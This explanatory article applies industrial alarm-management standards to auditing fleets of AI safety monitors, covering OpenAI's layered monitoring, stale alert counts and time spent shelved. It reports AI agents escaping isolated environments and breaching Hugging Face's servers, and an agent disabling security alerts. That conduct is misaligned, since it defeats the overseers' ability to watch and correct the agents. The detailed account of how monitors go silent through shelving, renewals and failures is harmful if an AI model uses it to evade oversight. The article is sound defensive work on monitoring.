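# Auditing standing and suppressed alarms across a fleet of AI safety monitors

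## How an alarm comes to be muted

Companies that develop advanced AI systems run automated checks, called monitors, on what those systems do. A developer's monitors together make up its fleet. A typical monitor reads the record of work done by an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and looks for signs that the agent has gone beyond its instructions. When it finds them, it can raise an alarm, a signal that something is wrong and that a person or response team must act.

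A monitor is muted when its alarms reach nobody. Engineers mute monitors that raise too many false alarms. Some are muted for an hour, others with no date for turning them back on. Automatic rules also mute monitors. A monitor can also become muted without anyone deciding to switch it off, because it breaks or loses its supply of data. An audit of the fleet tries to establish which monitors are muted, for how long, and how much AI activity goes unwatched as a result. It also covers alarms that stay on for days until people stop looking at them.

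Refineries, chemical plants and pipelines had both problems long before AI developers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from their control rooms.

### One alarm from start to finish

When a storage tank is filling too fast, an instrument measures the level, and the control system detects when it passes a setting that engineers chose in advance. The system then "annunciates" the alarm, as engineers say, by sounding a buzzer and either blinking a light on a panel or flashing a message on a screen. The operator acknowledges the alarm by pressing a button, which stops the buzzer and turns the blinking light solid, and then responds, perhaps by closing a valve. When the level has dropped back below the setting, the light goes out and the alarm has cleared. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guidance note from Britain's Institution of Chemical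 Engineers, describes the same arrangement, in which pressing the button does not put out the light.

An alarm about an AI system goes through similar stages. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, reported that in September 2026 an OpenAI model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment during a live training run. It took the company's monitors less than 15 minutes to raise an alert, and a person on the response team was looking into it three minutes after that. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1.

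A high-level alarm on a tank clears when the level falls back below its setting. A breach in a transcript stays there, so it is harder to say when its alarm has cleared. The developer has to choose what ends the alarm, such as the job stopping or an investigator closing the case. Until it does, it cannot say which of its alarms are still on.

Muting can break the sequence at several points. If the instrument has failed or no longer receives data, it detects nothing. If someone has suppressed the alarm, the instrument still detects the problem, but the operator isn't notified. The IChemE Safety Centre defines suppression as preventing the annunciation of an alarm to the operator while the alarm is active. A notification can also go to the wrong place, for example a message channel that nobody has read since the team that owned it broke up, so nobody acknowledges it. An alarm that an operator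 acknowledged last week but nobody has resolved is not muted, because its light is still on. However, it no longer draws anyone's attention, and a second fault that triggers the same light would change nothing on the panel.

### Where the terms come from

Three documents define the terms for these conditions. The oldest is EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based body whose members own and run industrial plants. The International Society of Automation, a professional body for control engineers, issued the American national standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and revised it in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets electrical standards worldwide, published IEC 62682 in 2014 and a second edition in 2022. EEMUA revised its guide in 2007 and 2013. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), includes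 the IEC's scheme for managing an alarm system over its life and has a separate section on shelved and suppressed alarms.

Plants needed the documents because digital control had made alarms easy to add. An alarm once required its own lamp and wiring, but an engineer could add one in software in a minute, and plants accumulated thousands. In July 1994 there was an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it. The IChemE Safety Centre says more generally that an alarm system nobody manages deteriorates over time, and that operators who cannot believe all their alarms develop a habit of ignoring them.

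Silencing the most troublesome alarms is a reasonable remedy, and the standards permit it. They distinguish the ways of doing so by who silences the alarm and what ends the silence.

| State | Meaning | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The condition that set off the alarm still holds | The condition returns to normal |
| Stale | A standing alarm has stayed on past a set age, usually 24 hours | The condition returns to normal |
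| Shelved | An operator has suppressed the alarm by hand for a limited time | A timer, or the operator before the timer runs out |
| Suppressed by design | A rule suppresses the alarm automatically, for example while equipment is idle | The circumstances named in the rule cease to apply |
| Out of service | Someone has suppressed the alarm, usually for repair or maintenance | Someone restores it |

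"Standing" and "stale" describe the condition behind the alarm, while the other terms describe what happens to the notification, so an alarm can be standing and shelved at once. ISA-18.2 defines a stale alarm as one that remains *annunciated* for an extended period, while EEMUA 191 defines it as a standing alarm that has been *active* for an extended period. If an operator shelves an alarm whose condition has held for two days, annunciation stops. The alarm is then no longer stale under the ISA wording, even though nothing in the plant has improved, but it is still stale under EEMUA's. A site that counts stale alarms from the operator's screen could lower its count just by shelving them, so the EEMUA wording suits an audit better.

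Sources also define shelving differently. ISA-18.2 includes in its definition a control that brings the alarm back, such as a time limit. The EEMUA note that the IChemE Safety Centre reproduces mentions only that a shelved alarm leaves the list and will not sound again until someone or something un-shelves it. The time limit separates shelving from taking an alarm out of service, because without it the alarm comes back only if somebody remembers to restore it.

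Suppression by design is often clearly right. A low-flow alarm on a pump that operators have switched off carries no information, and hiding it makes informative alarms easier to see. But the rule that hides it depends on accurate input. If the control system lists the pump as idle while it is running, the rule hides real low-flow alarms, and there is no human decision to review.

AI monitors can be muted in the same ways. An engineer on call might shelve a monitor for four hours while a noisy experiment runs. A rule might suppress alarms from jobs labeled "test". A team might take a monitor out of service while it rewrites the instructions for the model that does the checking. Each mute has a legitimate reason, but it can stay in place after that reason no longer applies.

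ISA-18.2 also divides the management of an alarm system into ten activities, from a written statement of principles (the "alarm philosophy") through design, operation and maintenance to audit. Engineers write suppression rules during design, operators shelve alarms during operation, and technicians take alarms out of service during maintenance. Because different groups make these decisions, none of them knows the combined effect unless someone reviews the decisions together.

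### A present-day fleet: OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes in some detail the company's fleet of monitors for catching misalignment. Misalignment here means conduct that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or manipulating a test. OpenAI had expanded the system after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

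The design uses little computing power on most activity and more on cases that look suspicious. NDTV Profit and *OpenAI* (2026), from the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI, describe it as follows.

- **Layer 0, activation probes.** These are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms in exchange. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.
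- **Layer 1, a reviewer model.** A second AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
- **Layer 2, investigating agents.** When the reviewer flags something, an AI agent reads further back in the history, reconstructs events and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. A security investigator looks for incidents that need intervention, and an alignment investigator looks for conduct worth studying.
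- **Layer 3, automated investigation.** For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with outside evidence such as network logs before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person.
- **Human responders.** Members of the security and training teams review the evidence, examine the affected systems and contain the incident. When paging is on, high-priority alerts typically reach them within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

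Reinforcement learning on the most advanced models skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, as does the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Work that skips Layer 3 goes directly from the security investigator to a responder.

Most signals between these layers are not alarms in the control-room sense, because they do not require a person to act. A probe's flag, for example, sends a transcript to another program. The alarm comes when the last automated stage alerts a responder. Muting an earlier stage can suppress that alarm just as effectively, since investigators cannot look into what the reviewer never sent them. If the probes stopped flagging, random sampling would still send the reviewer about one item in twenty, as long as the sampling kept running. But if the reviewer stopped, nothing would reach the investigators by this route.

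False alarms have already led OpenAI to limit which alerts page responders, and when. According to Diario TI, OpenAI pages responders at any hour only for frontier training. It limits pages about other traffic to working hours and has turned them off for internal Codex traffic. In control-room terms, the working-hours limit is suppression by design, because a fixed rule based on the time of day holds back the pages. The Codex setting looks more like an alarm out of service, because somebody has to turn it back on. People may still read the Codex alerts in a log, so whether those alerts are muted depends on whether anyone does, and how soon.

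The July incident gives some idea of how soon someone has to respond to an alert. When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its current monitors, the alert came about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and it concerns an evaluation, which on Diario TI's account would fall under the working-hours rule. An alert left overnight would probably still have been seen in time, but one left from Friday evening to Monday morning probably would not, unless the system had paused the work automatically. OpenAI is working on an automatic pause that takes effect if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

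Alerts about use outside the company go to different recipients. NDTV Profit notes that OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The customer then has some of the information needed to determine whether anyone is monitoring those alerts.

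### Three explanations for a quiet dashboard

When the fleet's dashboard shows no alarms, the agents may have behaved well, or they may have misbehaved while shelving, a rule or a maintenance setting suppressed the alarm. The monitor may also have stopped working, in which case the dashboard would show no alarms whatever the agents did.

Silence is hard to interpret in any fleet that does its job, because it is also what everyone hopes to see. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, an article on an earlier OpenAI monitor, gives an example from March 2026, when the monitor had operated for about five months without an alert at the highest severity. Taken alone, that record fits agents that did nothing terrible and a monitor that could not raise such an alert equally well. Steady lesser alerts over the same months would count against outright failure, though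 they would not prove that the monitor could raise the most severe ones. Industrial plants have the same problem in a sharper form. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that operators do not really need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they are most useful.

Suppression is usually easier to find than silent failure, because somebody changed a setting or wrote a rule, and a well-kept system records it. In a silent failure, a monitor stops working or reporting although nobody muted it, and there may be no record. The distinction is not always clear. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications.

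Engineers can design some systems so that a failure is obvious. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 to halt research jobs. Every request for output from a model in the company's research infrastructure needs authorisation from the service, and if the service goes down, the system refuses all requests. Researchers would notice at once because their work would stop. OpenAI's misalignment monitors, by contrast, run asynchronously, so training does not wait for each investigation to finish. This avoids delays, but if a monitor fails, training continues and the dashboard shows no alarms unless engineers have added another safeguard.

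A dashboard also shows nothing for activity that no monitor covers. OpenAI, for example, had no misalignment monitors active on the July evaluation. This is a gap in coverage, the share of AI activity that at least one working monitor checks and can report on. Adding a monitor would close the gap. Muting is harder to see from a list of monitors, because the muted monitor is still on the list and the activity appears to be monitored. How can a developer tell a fleet with nothing to report from one with suppressed alarms or failed monitors, and how can it measure how much of its monitoring is suppressed or has failed?

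## Counting alarms that stay on

An audit can begin with the alarms that are still on, because they are visible. The usual measure is the stale-alarm count, the number of alarms that have been standing for more than 24 hours. Operators sometimes ignore alarms that stay on too long, and may even disable the devices that produce them. *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from the Energy Institute, a British professional body for the energy industry, quotes a warning about such disabling from a standard handbook of industrial safety.

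The 24-hour cut-off is a convention. In a plant that works in shifts, it is long enough for every crew to have been on duty while the alarm was on. An alarm that has been on for 25 hours counts the same as one that has been on for a year, so an auditor should record each alarm's age as well as the total.

### Targets for a control room

According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the target for stale alarms is fewer than 5 in ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, and fewer than 10 in EEMUA 191. The Centre's guidance rates up to 20 as sub-optimal and more than 20 as poor. VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, gives the lower target as fewer than 5 "on any day", so a single day with 5 or more misses it. VanCamp managed alarm products at Emerson, which makes control systems, and was a voting member of the ISA-18.2 committee.

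The EEMUA figure may count all standing alarms, not only stale ones. *Alarm Management for SCADA control rooms*, a paper from ABB, an engineering company that helped to write EEMUA 191, gives the target as an average of fewer than 10 standing alarms, and a standing alarm can be one minute old. A console with 4 alarms from last week and 8 from this morning would meet the ISA and IEC target because only 4 are stale, but it would miss the target in ABB's version because all 12 are standing. EEMUA's higher number could therefore be the stricter target. A site that reports against EEMUA needs to state whether its count includes recent alarms. It should also check the current edition, because the IChemE Safety Centre took its figures from the 2013 edition, which EEMUA replaced in 2024.

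### What the surveys found

The best-known survey figures suggest that most plants were nowhere near these targets. The Energy Institute printed them beside the EEMUA recommendations:

| | Average alarms per day | Average standing alarms |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 144 | 9 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 50 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 100 |
| Power | 2,000 | 65 |
| Other industries | 900 | 35 |

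Their origin is harder to establish. The Energy Institute credits them only to "Matrikon", a Canadian company that sold alarm-management software. *Advanced Analysis and Redesign of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Kondaveeti, 2013), a doctoral thesis that Matrikon helped to fund, gives the same standing-alarm averages for the three named industries and attributes them to an industrial survey by the company. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) cites a handbook on alarm management for a study that also compared 39 plants in these industries with the EEMUA benchmarks. This is probably the same survey. None of the three sources gives its date, but it was in print by 2011, so the data are at least 15 years old.

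Thirty-nine plants in four groups average about ten per group. In a group of ten, one plant with 500 standing alarms would add 50 to the average, which equals the entire oil and gas figure. The sample may also overrepresent plants with bad alarm systems, since a company that sells remedies for them is likely to see many. Wang and colleagues also point out that most published alarm statistics don't account for the number of operators. If a petrochemical site with 100 standing alarms had five consoles, each operator would face about 20.

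The survey is reasonable evidence that plants commonly had dozens of alarms on at once, but weak evidence that petrochemical plants had twice as many as oil and gas plants. It counted standing alarms of every age, so it does not show how many plants met the target of fewer than 5 stale alarms.

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) has a clearer sample, but its published results are less useful here. Reising and Montgomery collected 90 monthly data sets from 37 consoles, each normally run by one operator. They recorded the average number of standing alarms on each console but did not publish those averages. They also acknowledged that companies had tended to submit data from their better consoles.

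### Three ways to count the same week

Two sites with identical alarms can report different stale counts. An alarm log records when an alarm comes on and when it clears. As VanCamp notes, it doesn't record when an alarm turns 24 hours old, so plants work that out in one of three ways.

An analyst can match each alarm's start in the log with its end and count the pairs more than 24 hours apart. An operator can print the list of active alarms and count those more than 24 hours old. Or software can track the age of every alarm and add one to a total whenever one passes 24 hours.

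An example log covers seven days and ten alarms. Four began days before the log opens and are still on when it closes. Five came on during the week and stayed on for more than 24 hours. Three of those five cleared, and two are still on when the log closes. The tenth alarm cleared after 5 hours.

| Alarms | Start-and-end pairs | Snapshot at the end of the week | Crossings of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
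| 4 began earlier, still on | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 passed 24 hours, then cleared | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 passed 24 hours, still on | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 cleared after 5 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Stale alarms reported** | **3** | **6** | **5** |

Nine of the ten alarms were stale at some point in the week, and no method finds all nine. Whether the site appears to meet the target of fewer than 5 also depends on the method. Matching pairs gives 3, which meets the target, but it leaves out the four oldest alarms because they neither start nor end inside the log. The longer an alarm stays on, the more likely this method is to miss it.

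The other two counts are related like a bank balance and its deposits and withdrawals. Four alarms were already stale when the week began, five more became stale, and three stale ones cleared, so 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 were stale at the end. The total for the week is 4 + 5 = 9. A site that takes a snapshot every Sunday night and counts crossings in between can reconstruct everything in the table.

The snapshot is the right count to compare with a target of fewer than 5 stale alarms on any day, because the target also applies to a single moment. Crossings accumulate, so a monthly report will show about four times as many as a weekly one from the same plant. Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* recommends running the current-alarm report at regular intervals while the plant is operating normally. The right interval depends on which alarms the site is willing to miss. An alarm that lasts 30 hours is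 stale for only 6 of them, so a daily snapshot has a one in four chance of catching it, but it will catch any alarm that lasts 48 hours or more.

VanCamp advises caution when comparing stale counts between sites that use different software. Within one site, VanCamp treats the trend as an informal sign of how well the whole alarm programme is working, as long as the counting method stays the same.

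### How arrivals and durations produce the count

A site can have many standing alarms because new ones arrive often or because each one lasts a long time. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues that John Little proved in 1961, connects the two:

average number standing = arrival rate × average duration

If 6 alarms arrive per hour and each lasts 1.5 hours on average, then an average of 9 are standing at any time. Little's law holds for any mixture of long and short alarms, provided that the average covers a long enough period and the number of standing alarms does not grow steadily throughout it.

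These are the EEMUA figures, since 144 alarms a day is 6 an hour. Dividing standing alarms by the arrival rate in the survey gives an average duration of 1.0 hour in oil and gas, 1.6 hours in petrochemicals and 0.8 hours in power. So the average alarm in the surveyed plants lasted about as long as the recommended figures imply, and the plants had more alarms standing because 8 to 14 times as many arrived. The daily rates are not entirely reliable, because the same Energy Institute table lists 8 alarms per ten minutes for power plants, whereas 2,000 a day would be about 14. Using the ten-minute rates instead gives durations between 1.4 and 1.9 hours, which leads to the same conclusion.

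However, an average duration can hide large differences between alarms. Wang and colleagues show a temperature alarm at a Chinese power station that came on 105 times in one hour because of electrical noise, never for more than about two seconds. Those 105 alarms lasted at most 210 seconds in total, so they added less than 0.06 to the average number standing during that hour. An alarm on a valve that stays stuck all week arrives once and adds 1 to the average throughout the week. Engineers call an alarm that repeatedly switches on and off like the temperature alarm "chattering", and one analysis that Wang and colleagues cite found that chattering produced over 70% of alarms on average across 75 systems. In plants like that, an average duration of about an hour would mean many alarms lasting seconds and a few lasting days or weeks.

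This affects what a site should repair. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant with about one alarm a minute and 30 standing alarms. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and altered another 15%. The alarm rate then fell by 26%, and the number of standing alarms fell to 8. The lower rate alone would have left about 22 standing. If both standing counts are averages, Little's law gives an average duration of 30 minutes before the work and about 11 minutes after it, so most of the drop in standing alarms came from alarms clearing sooner.

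In Reising and Montgomery's statistical model of alarm rates, consoles with more standing alarms also had higher rates, as expected if alarm durations were similar across consoles. The model accounted for only about half of the variation in rates.

The law also applies to stale alarms. Their average number equals the rate at which alarms pass 24 hours multiplied by the average time they stay on after that. In the worked example, five alarms a week pass 24 hours, so the site can average fewer than five stale alarms only if they stay on for less than another week on average.

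### Why alarms stay on

Often nothing is wrong when an alarm stays on. At the Chinese power station, for example, a pump shut down because demand had fallen to zero, and its low-flow alarm came on. Such an alarm can stay on until the pump restarts. VanCamp lists standby and idle equipment among the common causes of stale alarms, along with routine changes of operating state that the alarm system cannot track.

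Other alarms stay on because engineers changed the plant without removing alarms for conditions that no longer matter. VanCamp takes this as a sign that the site manages changes poorly. A fleet of AI monitors would have the same problem if a developer approved a new tool for its agents but kept a monitor that treats every use of the tool as a violation.

An alarm can also stay on because its settings make it hard to clear. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents operate a chemical process, a high alarm comes on when a measurement reaches a limit *L* and clears only when the measurement falls below *L* − *h*. The margin *h*, which engineers call hysteresis or a deadband, prevents chattering. For a liquid level, Kondaveeti gives 5% of the operating range as the usual starting point. A high alarm set at 90% of a tank's range would then clear below 85%. With a 15% margin, it would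 clear only below 75%, so in a tank that normally runs at 80% it would stay on once it sounded.

Some stale alarms indicate real faults awaiting repair. The operator has done everything possible from the control room, and the alarm stays on until a technician arrives. VanCamp considers this a misuse of the alarm system, which then serves as a list of outstanding maintenance. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that a stale alarm may also mean something more serious, that the plant is running outside its safe operating limits. Someone therefore has to check each alarm to find out which of these explanations applies, rather than deleting the whole list.

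### What "standing" means for an AI monitor

A tank-level alarm clears when the level drops back into its normal range, but a flagged transcript never returns to normal, so a developer counting standing alarms needs another way to decide when an alarm has cleared. There are three reasonable options, and they can give very different counts.

The simplest method is to count unresolved alerts by age. An alert is standing from when the monitor raises it until a person closes the case. Its age should include the time before anyone opens it, because the count is meant to catch alerts that nobody opens for two days. Most developers with a ticketing system could do this immediately.

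By Little's law, a few slow alerts can make up most of a count of open alerts. Suppose responders receive 40 alerts a day, close 39 of them in half an hour each, and take ten days to close the other one. On average, about 10.8 alerts are open, and 10 of those are the slow kind. Halving the number of routine alerts would save the team a lot of work but reduce the average count by only 0.4.

However, this method measures how quickly people close alerts, and closing an alert does not necessarily fix the problem. If a fault in a training environment leads agents to attempt the same forbidden action every day, responders may close each alert within the hour as a known issue. The count of old alerts would then stay at zero for as long as the fault lasted.

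Grouping alerts by cause deals with that. All the alerts from the faulty environment count as one alarm, which begins with the first alert and clears when no more have arrived for a set quiet period. This is closer to what "alarm" means in a plant, because the alarm lasts roughly as long as the condition does. However, someone has to decide which alerts share a cause. A new problem can be missed if the groups are so broad that its alerts are counted under an existing alarm, and one fault can look like dozens if the groups are too narrow.

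The rarer the behaviour, the longer the quiet period must be. Suppose a fault affects one job in 1,000, the developer runs 500 such jobs a day, and the monitor catches every case. The chance of a day without alerts while the fault is still present is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so with a one-day quiet period the developer would usually declare the fault over too soon. To cut that chance to 5%, the developer must wait for about 3,000 jobs without an alert, which takes six days. If the monitor catches only half the cases, the wait doubles to 12 days. Time when the monitor was muted or the jobs were not running does not count towards the quiet period.

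The third candidate is based on how often the monitor fires instead of on individual alerts. If the monitor usually flags 2 transcripts in 1,000 and has flagged 6 in 1,000 since Tuesday, the developer treats this as one alarm that has been standing since Tuesday. Of the three candidates, this one most resembles a tank gauge, because the flag rate can cross a limit and come back, and engineers can give it a deadband.

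Its weakness is the word "usually". Many dashboards compare today's figure with a moving average, which gradually rises when a fault keeps the figure high. If a monitor has been flagging 20 transcripts a day and a fault raises that to 60, an alarm set to be on whenever the daily figure exceeds twice the average of the previous 30 days will come on. After eight days at 60, the average is almost 31 and the limit is above 60, so the alarm clears with the fault still there. A baseline that stays fixed until someone deliberately changes it avoids this.

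Two cases show how far apart the counts can be.

| Case | Unresolved alerts over 24 hours old | Causes active for over 24 hours | Monitors above their usual rate for over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault produces 30 alerts a day for six days, and responders close each within two hours | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A monitor raises one serious alert, which nobody reads for three days | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that adopted only one of these measures would miss one of the two cases. The best approximation to a standing alarm is probably to combine them by grouping alerts by cause and keeping each group open until both the quiet period has passed and a person has recorded what resolved it. That rule gives a count of 1 in both cases. The firing rate is more useful as a check on the monitor itself, because a lasting change in the rate can come from new instructions to the model that does the checking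 as easily as from a change in the agents.

### Whether the plant targets transfer

The evidence behind the ISA-18.2 limit of 5 does not support applying it to a fleet of AI monitors. VanCamp writes that the published targets rest in large part on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and that more human factors research is needed to validate them. ABB calls its figures rough estimates that each control room should adapt. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its bands suit large process plants with a central control room, and that other industries will need to recalibrate them.

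Some other alarm targets have better support. Reising and Montgomery describe earlier research that timed operators in simulator training and estimated that responding to an alarm takes about 49 seconds. If operators should be busy no more than 80% of the time, each alarm needs about a minute, which agrees with EEMUA's limit of 10 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset. Neither VanCamp nor the IChemE Safety Centre offers a similar derivation for stale alarms. Companies in Reising and Montgomery's study still criticized the rate targets as "devoid of context" because they ignored the size and complexity of the plant.

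The shipping industry has recently tried using the industrial measures. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) applies them to more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships. According to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026), fewer than half of the ships met a benchmark of fewer than 30 alarms an hour. On one cruise ship, crews and engineers reduced alarms by almost 50% in six months through routine work such as correcting valve installations and replacing faulty sensors. The measures evidently helped people find problems worth fixing on ships. But these results concern how often alarms arrive, and do not establish that any particular limit is right for a ship.

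The other obstacle is that a limit of 5 is suited to one person at one console, who can remember five old alarms and still notice a sixth. A developer's alerts may go to 20 teams. If each team has 4 stale alarms, every team meets the target while the company has 80. If the company applies the limit to the whole fleet instead, it will almost always miss the target as the fleet grows, and people will stop paying attention to the target. The count should therefore be per queue (a group of people who share one list of alerts), with the company-wide total beside it. It should exclude alerts that only another AI model reads, since the target concerns human attention.

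A developer can use its own records to set a starting limit on stale alerts, meaning those open for more than 24 hours. Suppose a queue receives 12 alerts a day and 5% of them become stale, or 0.6 a day. If those take another four days to resolve on average, Little's law gives an average of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 stale alerts at any time. If problems arise independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, so it will reach 5 or more on about one day in ten and 7 or more on about one day in 86, even when nothing unusual is happening. A warning at 7 would therefore be a better sign of deterioration than a warning at 5. Whether an average of 2.4 stale alerts is acceptable depends on what they are about, and can't be calculated from the queue's history.

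The 24-hour threshold is too long for the most serious alerts. Under the plant convention, the alert in OpenAI's replay of its July incident would have counted as an ordinary open case for the first 24 of its 30-odd hours of warning. An alert about an agent escaping its environment might reasonably count as stale after an hour, with a target of zero stale alerts.

Responders can meet any of these limits by shelving alarms instead of resolving them, because a shelved alarm comes off the list. VanCamp therefore advises reviewing manually suppressed alarms together with stale ones.

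## Measuring time spent shelved

A well-run alarm system records when each shelving began and ended. An auditor can use these records to work out how much of a fleet people have muted by hand, and for how long. The calculation needs care because repeated short shelvings can keep a monitor silent all week without any single log entry showing it.

### From permission to automatic return

The industrial safety consultancy exida says in *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms* that ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 require control systems to offer shelving, but that many plants hesitate to let operators use it. In *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), which draws on EEMUA 191, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate calls shelving a "last resort" for nuisance alarms that filters and automatic rules have missed.

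The most detailed procedure is in exida's *Alarm Philosophy Document Template* (2011), a model rulebook for plants that want to comply with ISA-18.2. An operator can shelve medium- and low-priority alarms without approval. Shelving a safety-critical or highest-priority alarm requires a risk assessment and the shift supervisor's approval. AVEVA's industrial software enforces a similar division by default, preventing operators from shelving alarms of critical or high severity.

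A developer could divide its monitors in the same way, but it also has to consider what its agents can do. OpenAI has described an agent that disabled security alerts after misreading an instruction about Slack messages. An agent's credentials should therefore not let it shelve the monitors that watch it. A researcher whose experiment keeps setting off a monitor should need a second person's approval to shelve it.

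The operator then gives a reason. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate suggests recording who made the change, why, and how long they expect it to last. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) describes a dialog box for entering the reason, which the company says conforms to IEC 62682's traceability requirements. An auditor can check whether a reason still applies only if it is specific. For example, "false alarms from the load test that ends on Thursday" no longer applies on Friday, but "too noisy" gives the auditor nothing to check.

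For the time limit, exida recommends a maximum of one working shift, after which the alarm returns automatically unless the operator has confirmed the shelving again. Siemens' summary of ISA-18.2 mentions a preset time but no maximum. The OPC Foundation's standard for exchanging data between industrial systems also allows "one-shot" shelving, which lasts until the alarm clears. That works for a low-level alarm on a tank that is out of use, because the shelving ends when the tank starts operating again. It works less well for an AI monitor, where one-shot shelving could last indefinitely unless the developer has defined when an alarm clears.

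Operators need to be able to see when an alarm is shelved. exida asks for a running total and a full list, which operators must review at every change of shift. If the system cannot unshelve alarms automatically, the incoming shift has to accept each shelved alarm and the time when its shelving should end. Siemens says a shelved alarm should disappear from the plant diagrams, while exida and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate want a marker left there. A marker such as "Shelved until 16:00" seems better for a dashboard of AI monitors, where operators could mistake a blank space for good behaviour.

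When shelving ends, the alarm returns, but software differs in how it handles anything the alarm detected in the meantime. Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms*, a help page for water-management software, explains that the system immediately sends notifications for an alarm that came on during shelving and is still active when it ends. *Shelve Alarms*, from VTScada, another control-system maker, explains that an alarm no longer needs acknowledgement if its measurement returned to normal during shelving. VTScada applies the same rule to "trip" alarms, which have no normal state to return to.

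A flagged transcript resembles a trip alarm, so if a developer copied VTScada's rule, a serious flag raised at 2 a.m. during a four-hour shelving might never reach anyone, even though the monitor came back on time at 4 a.m. An AI monitor should therefore keep running while shelved, store its flags, and deliver them when the shelving ends.

### The missing target

There appears to be no published target for shelved alarms. The second edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), has headings for shelving functions, shelving records and the review at shift change. Its list of performance metrics has a heading for stale alarms but none for shelved ones. Siemens' table of ISA-18.2 targets has no entry for shelving either. The contents list of EEMUA's 2024 guide includes a benchmark for standing alarms and a section on when shelving is allowable, but no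 benchmark for shelving. The IChemE Safety Centre lists shelved alarms among three things to measure while a plant is stable, but gives targets only for the other two.

Zero shelving is not obviously the right target, because an operator who never shelves an alarm may have no nuisance alarms or may be ignoring them. The one-shift limit from exida applies to each shelving, so it does not restrict how many alarms are shelved at once.

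ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) separates monitoring, or measuring an alarm system, from assessment, or comparing the measurements with stated goals. A developer can start monitoring its shelvings immediately but must set the goals itself.

### Four measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Number shelved now | Count the monitors on the shelf at one moment |
| Shelved share | Divide the hours that monitors spent shelved by the hours that all monitors should have been in service |
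| Longest continuous shelving | Find the longest unbroken period for any one monitor, after joining renewals |
| Renewals | Count how often someone extended or replaced a shelving before the monitor had a real chance to alert |

Suppose a developer runs 200 monitors for a 30-day month of 720 hours, or 144,000 monitor-hours in total. If the monitors were shelved for 1,090 of those monitor-hours, the shelved share is 1,090 / 144,000, or about 0.76%.

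The first two measures are closely related. Dividing 1,090 by 720 gives an average of about 1.5 monitors shelved at any time, and dividing that average by 200 again gives about 0.76%. A developer without a good log can therefore estimate the share from regular counts of shelved monitors. WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving and suppression*, the documentation for an industrial control system, describes a dashboard that updates its count of shelved alerts every 30 seconds. A developer that stored a similar count for its monitors could average the readings over the month and divide by the size of the fleet.

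The share gives every monitor equal weight, whether it checks half of all agent activity or a few jobs a week. In a fleet of 200, an important monitor shelved all month adds only 0.5 percentage points to the share, so the report needs a separate line for the longest shelving.

### Joining renewals

Suppose an engineer shelves a monitor for 8 hours and then renews the shelving 20 times without a gap. The log has 21 entries of 8 hours each, and the monitor has been silent for 21 × 8 = 168 hours, or one week.

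| | Entries as logged | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shelvings | 21 | 1 |
| Longest shelving | 8 hours | 168 hours |
| Renewals | Not shown | 20 |
| Total time shelved | 168 hours | 168 hours |

The exida limit on shelving is one shift, but the operator may confirm a shelving before it runs out, and exida sets no limit on the number of confirmations. With 8-hour shifts, a monitor can therefore be off for a week while every log entry complies. The total hours are right whether or not consecutive entries are joined, but nothing else in the unjoined log shows that the monitor was off for a week.

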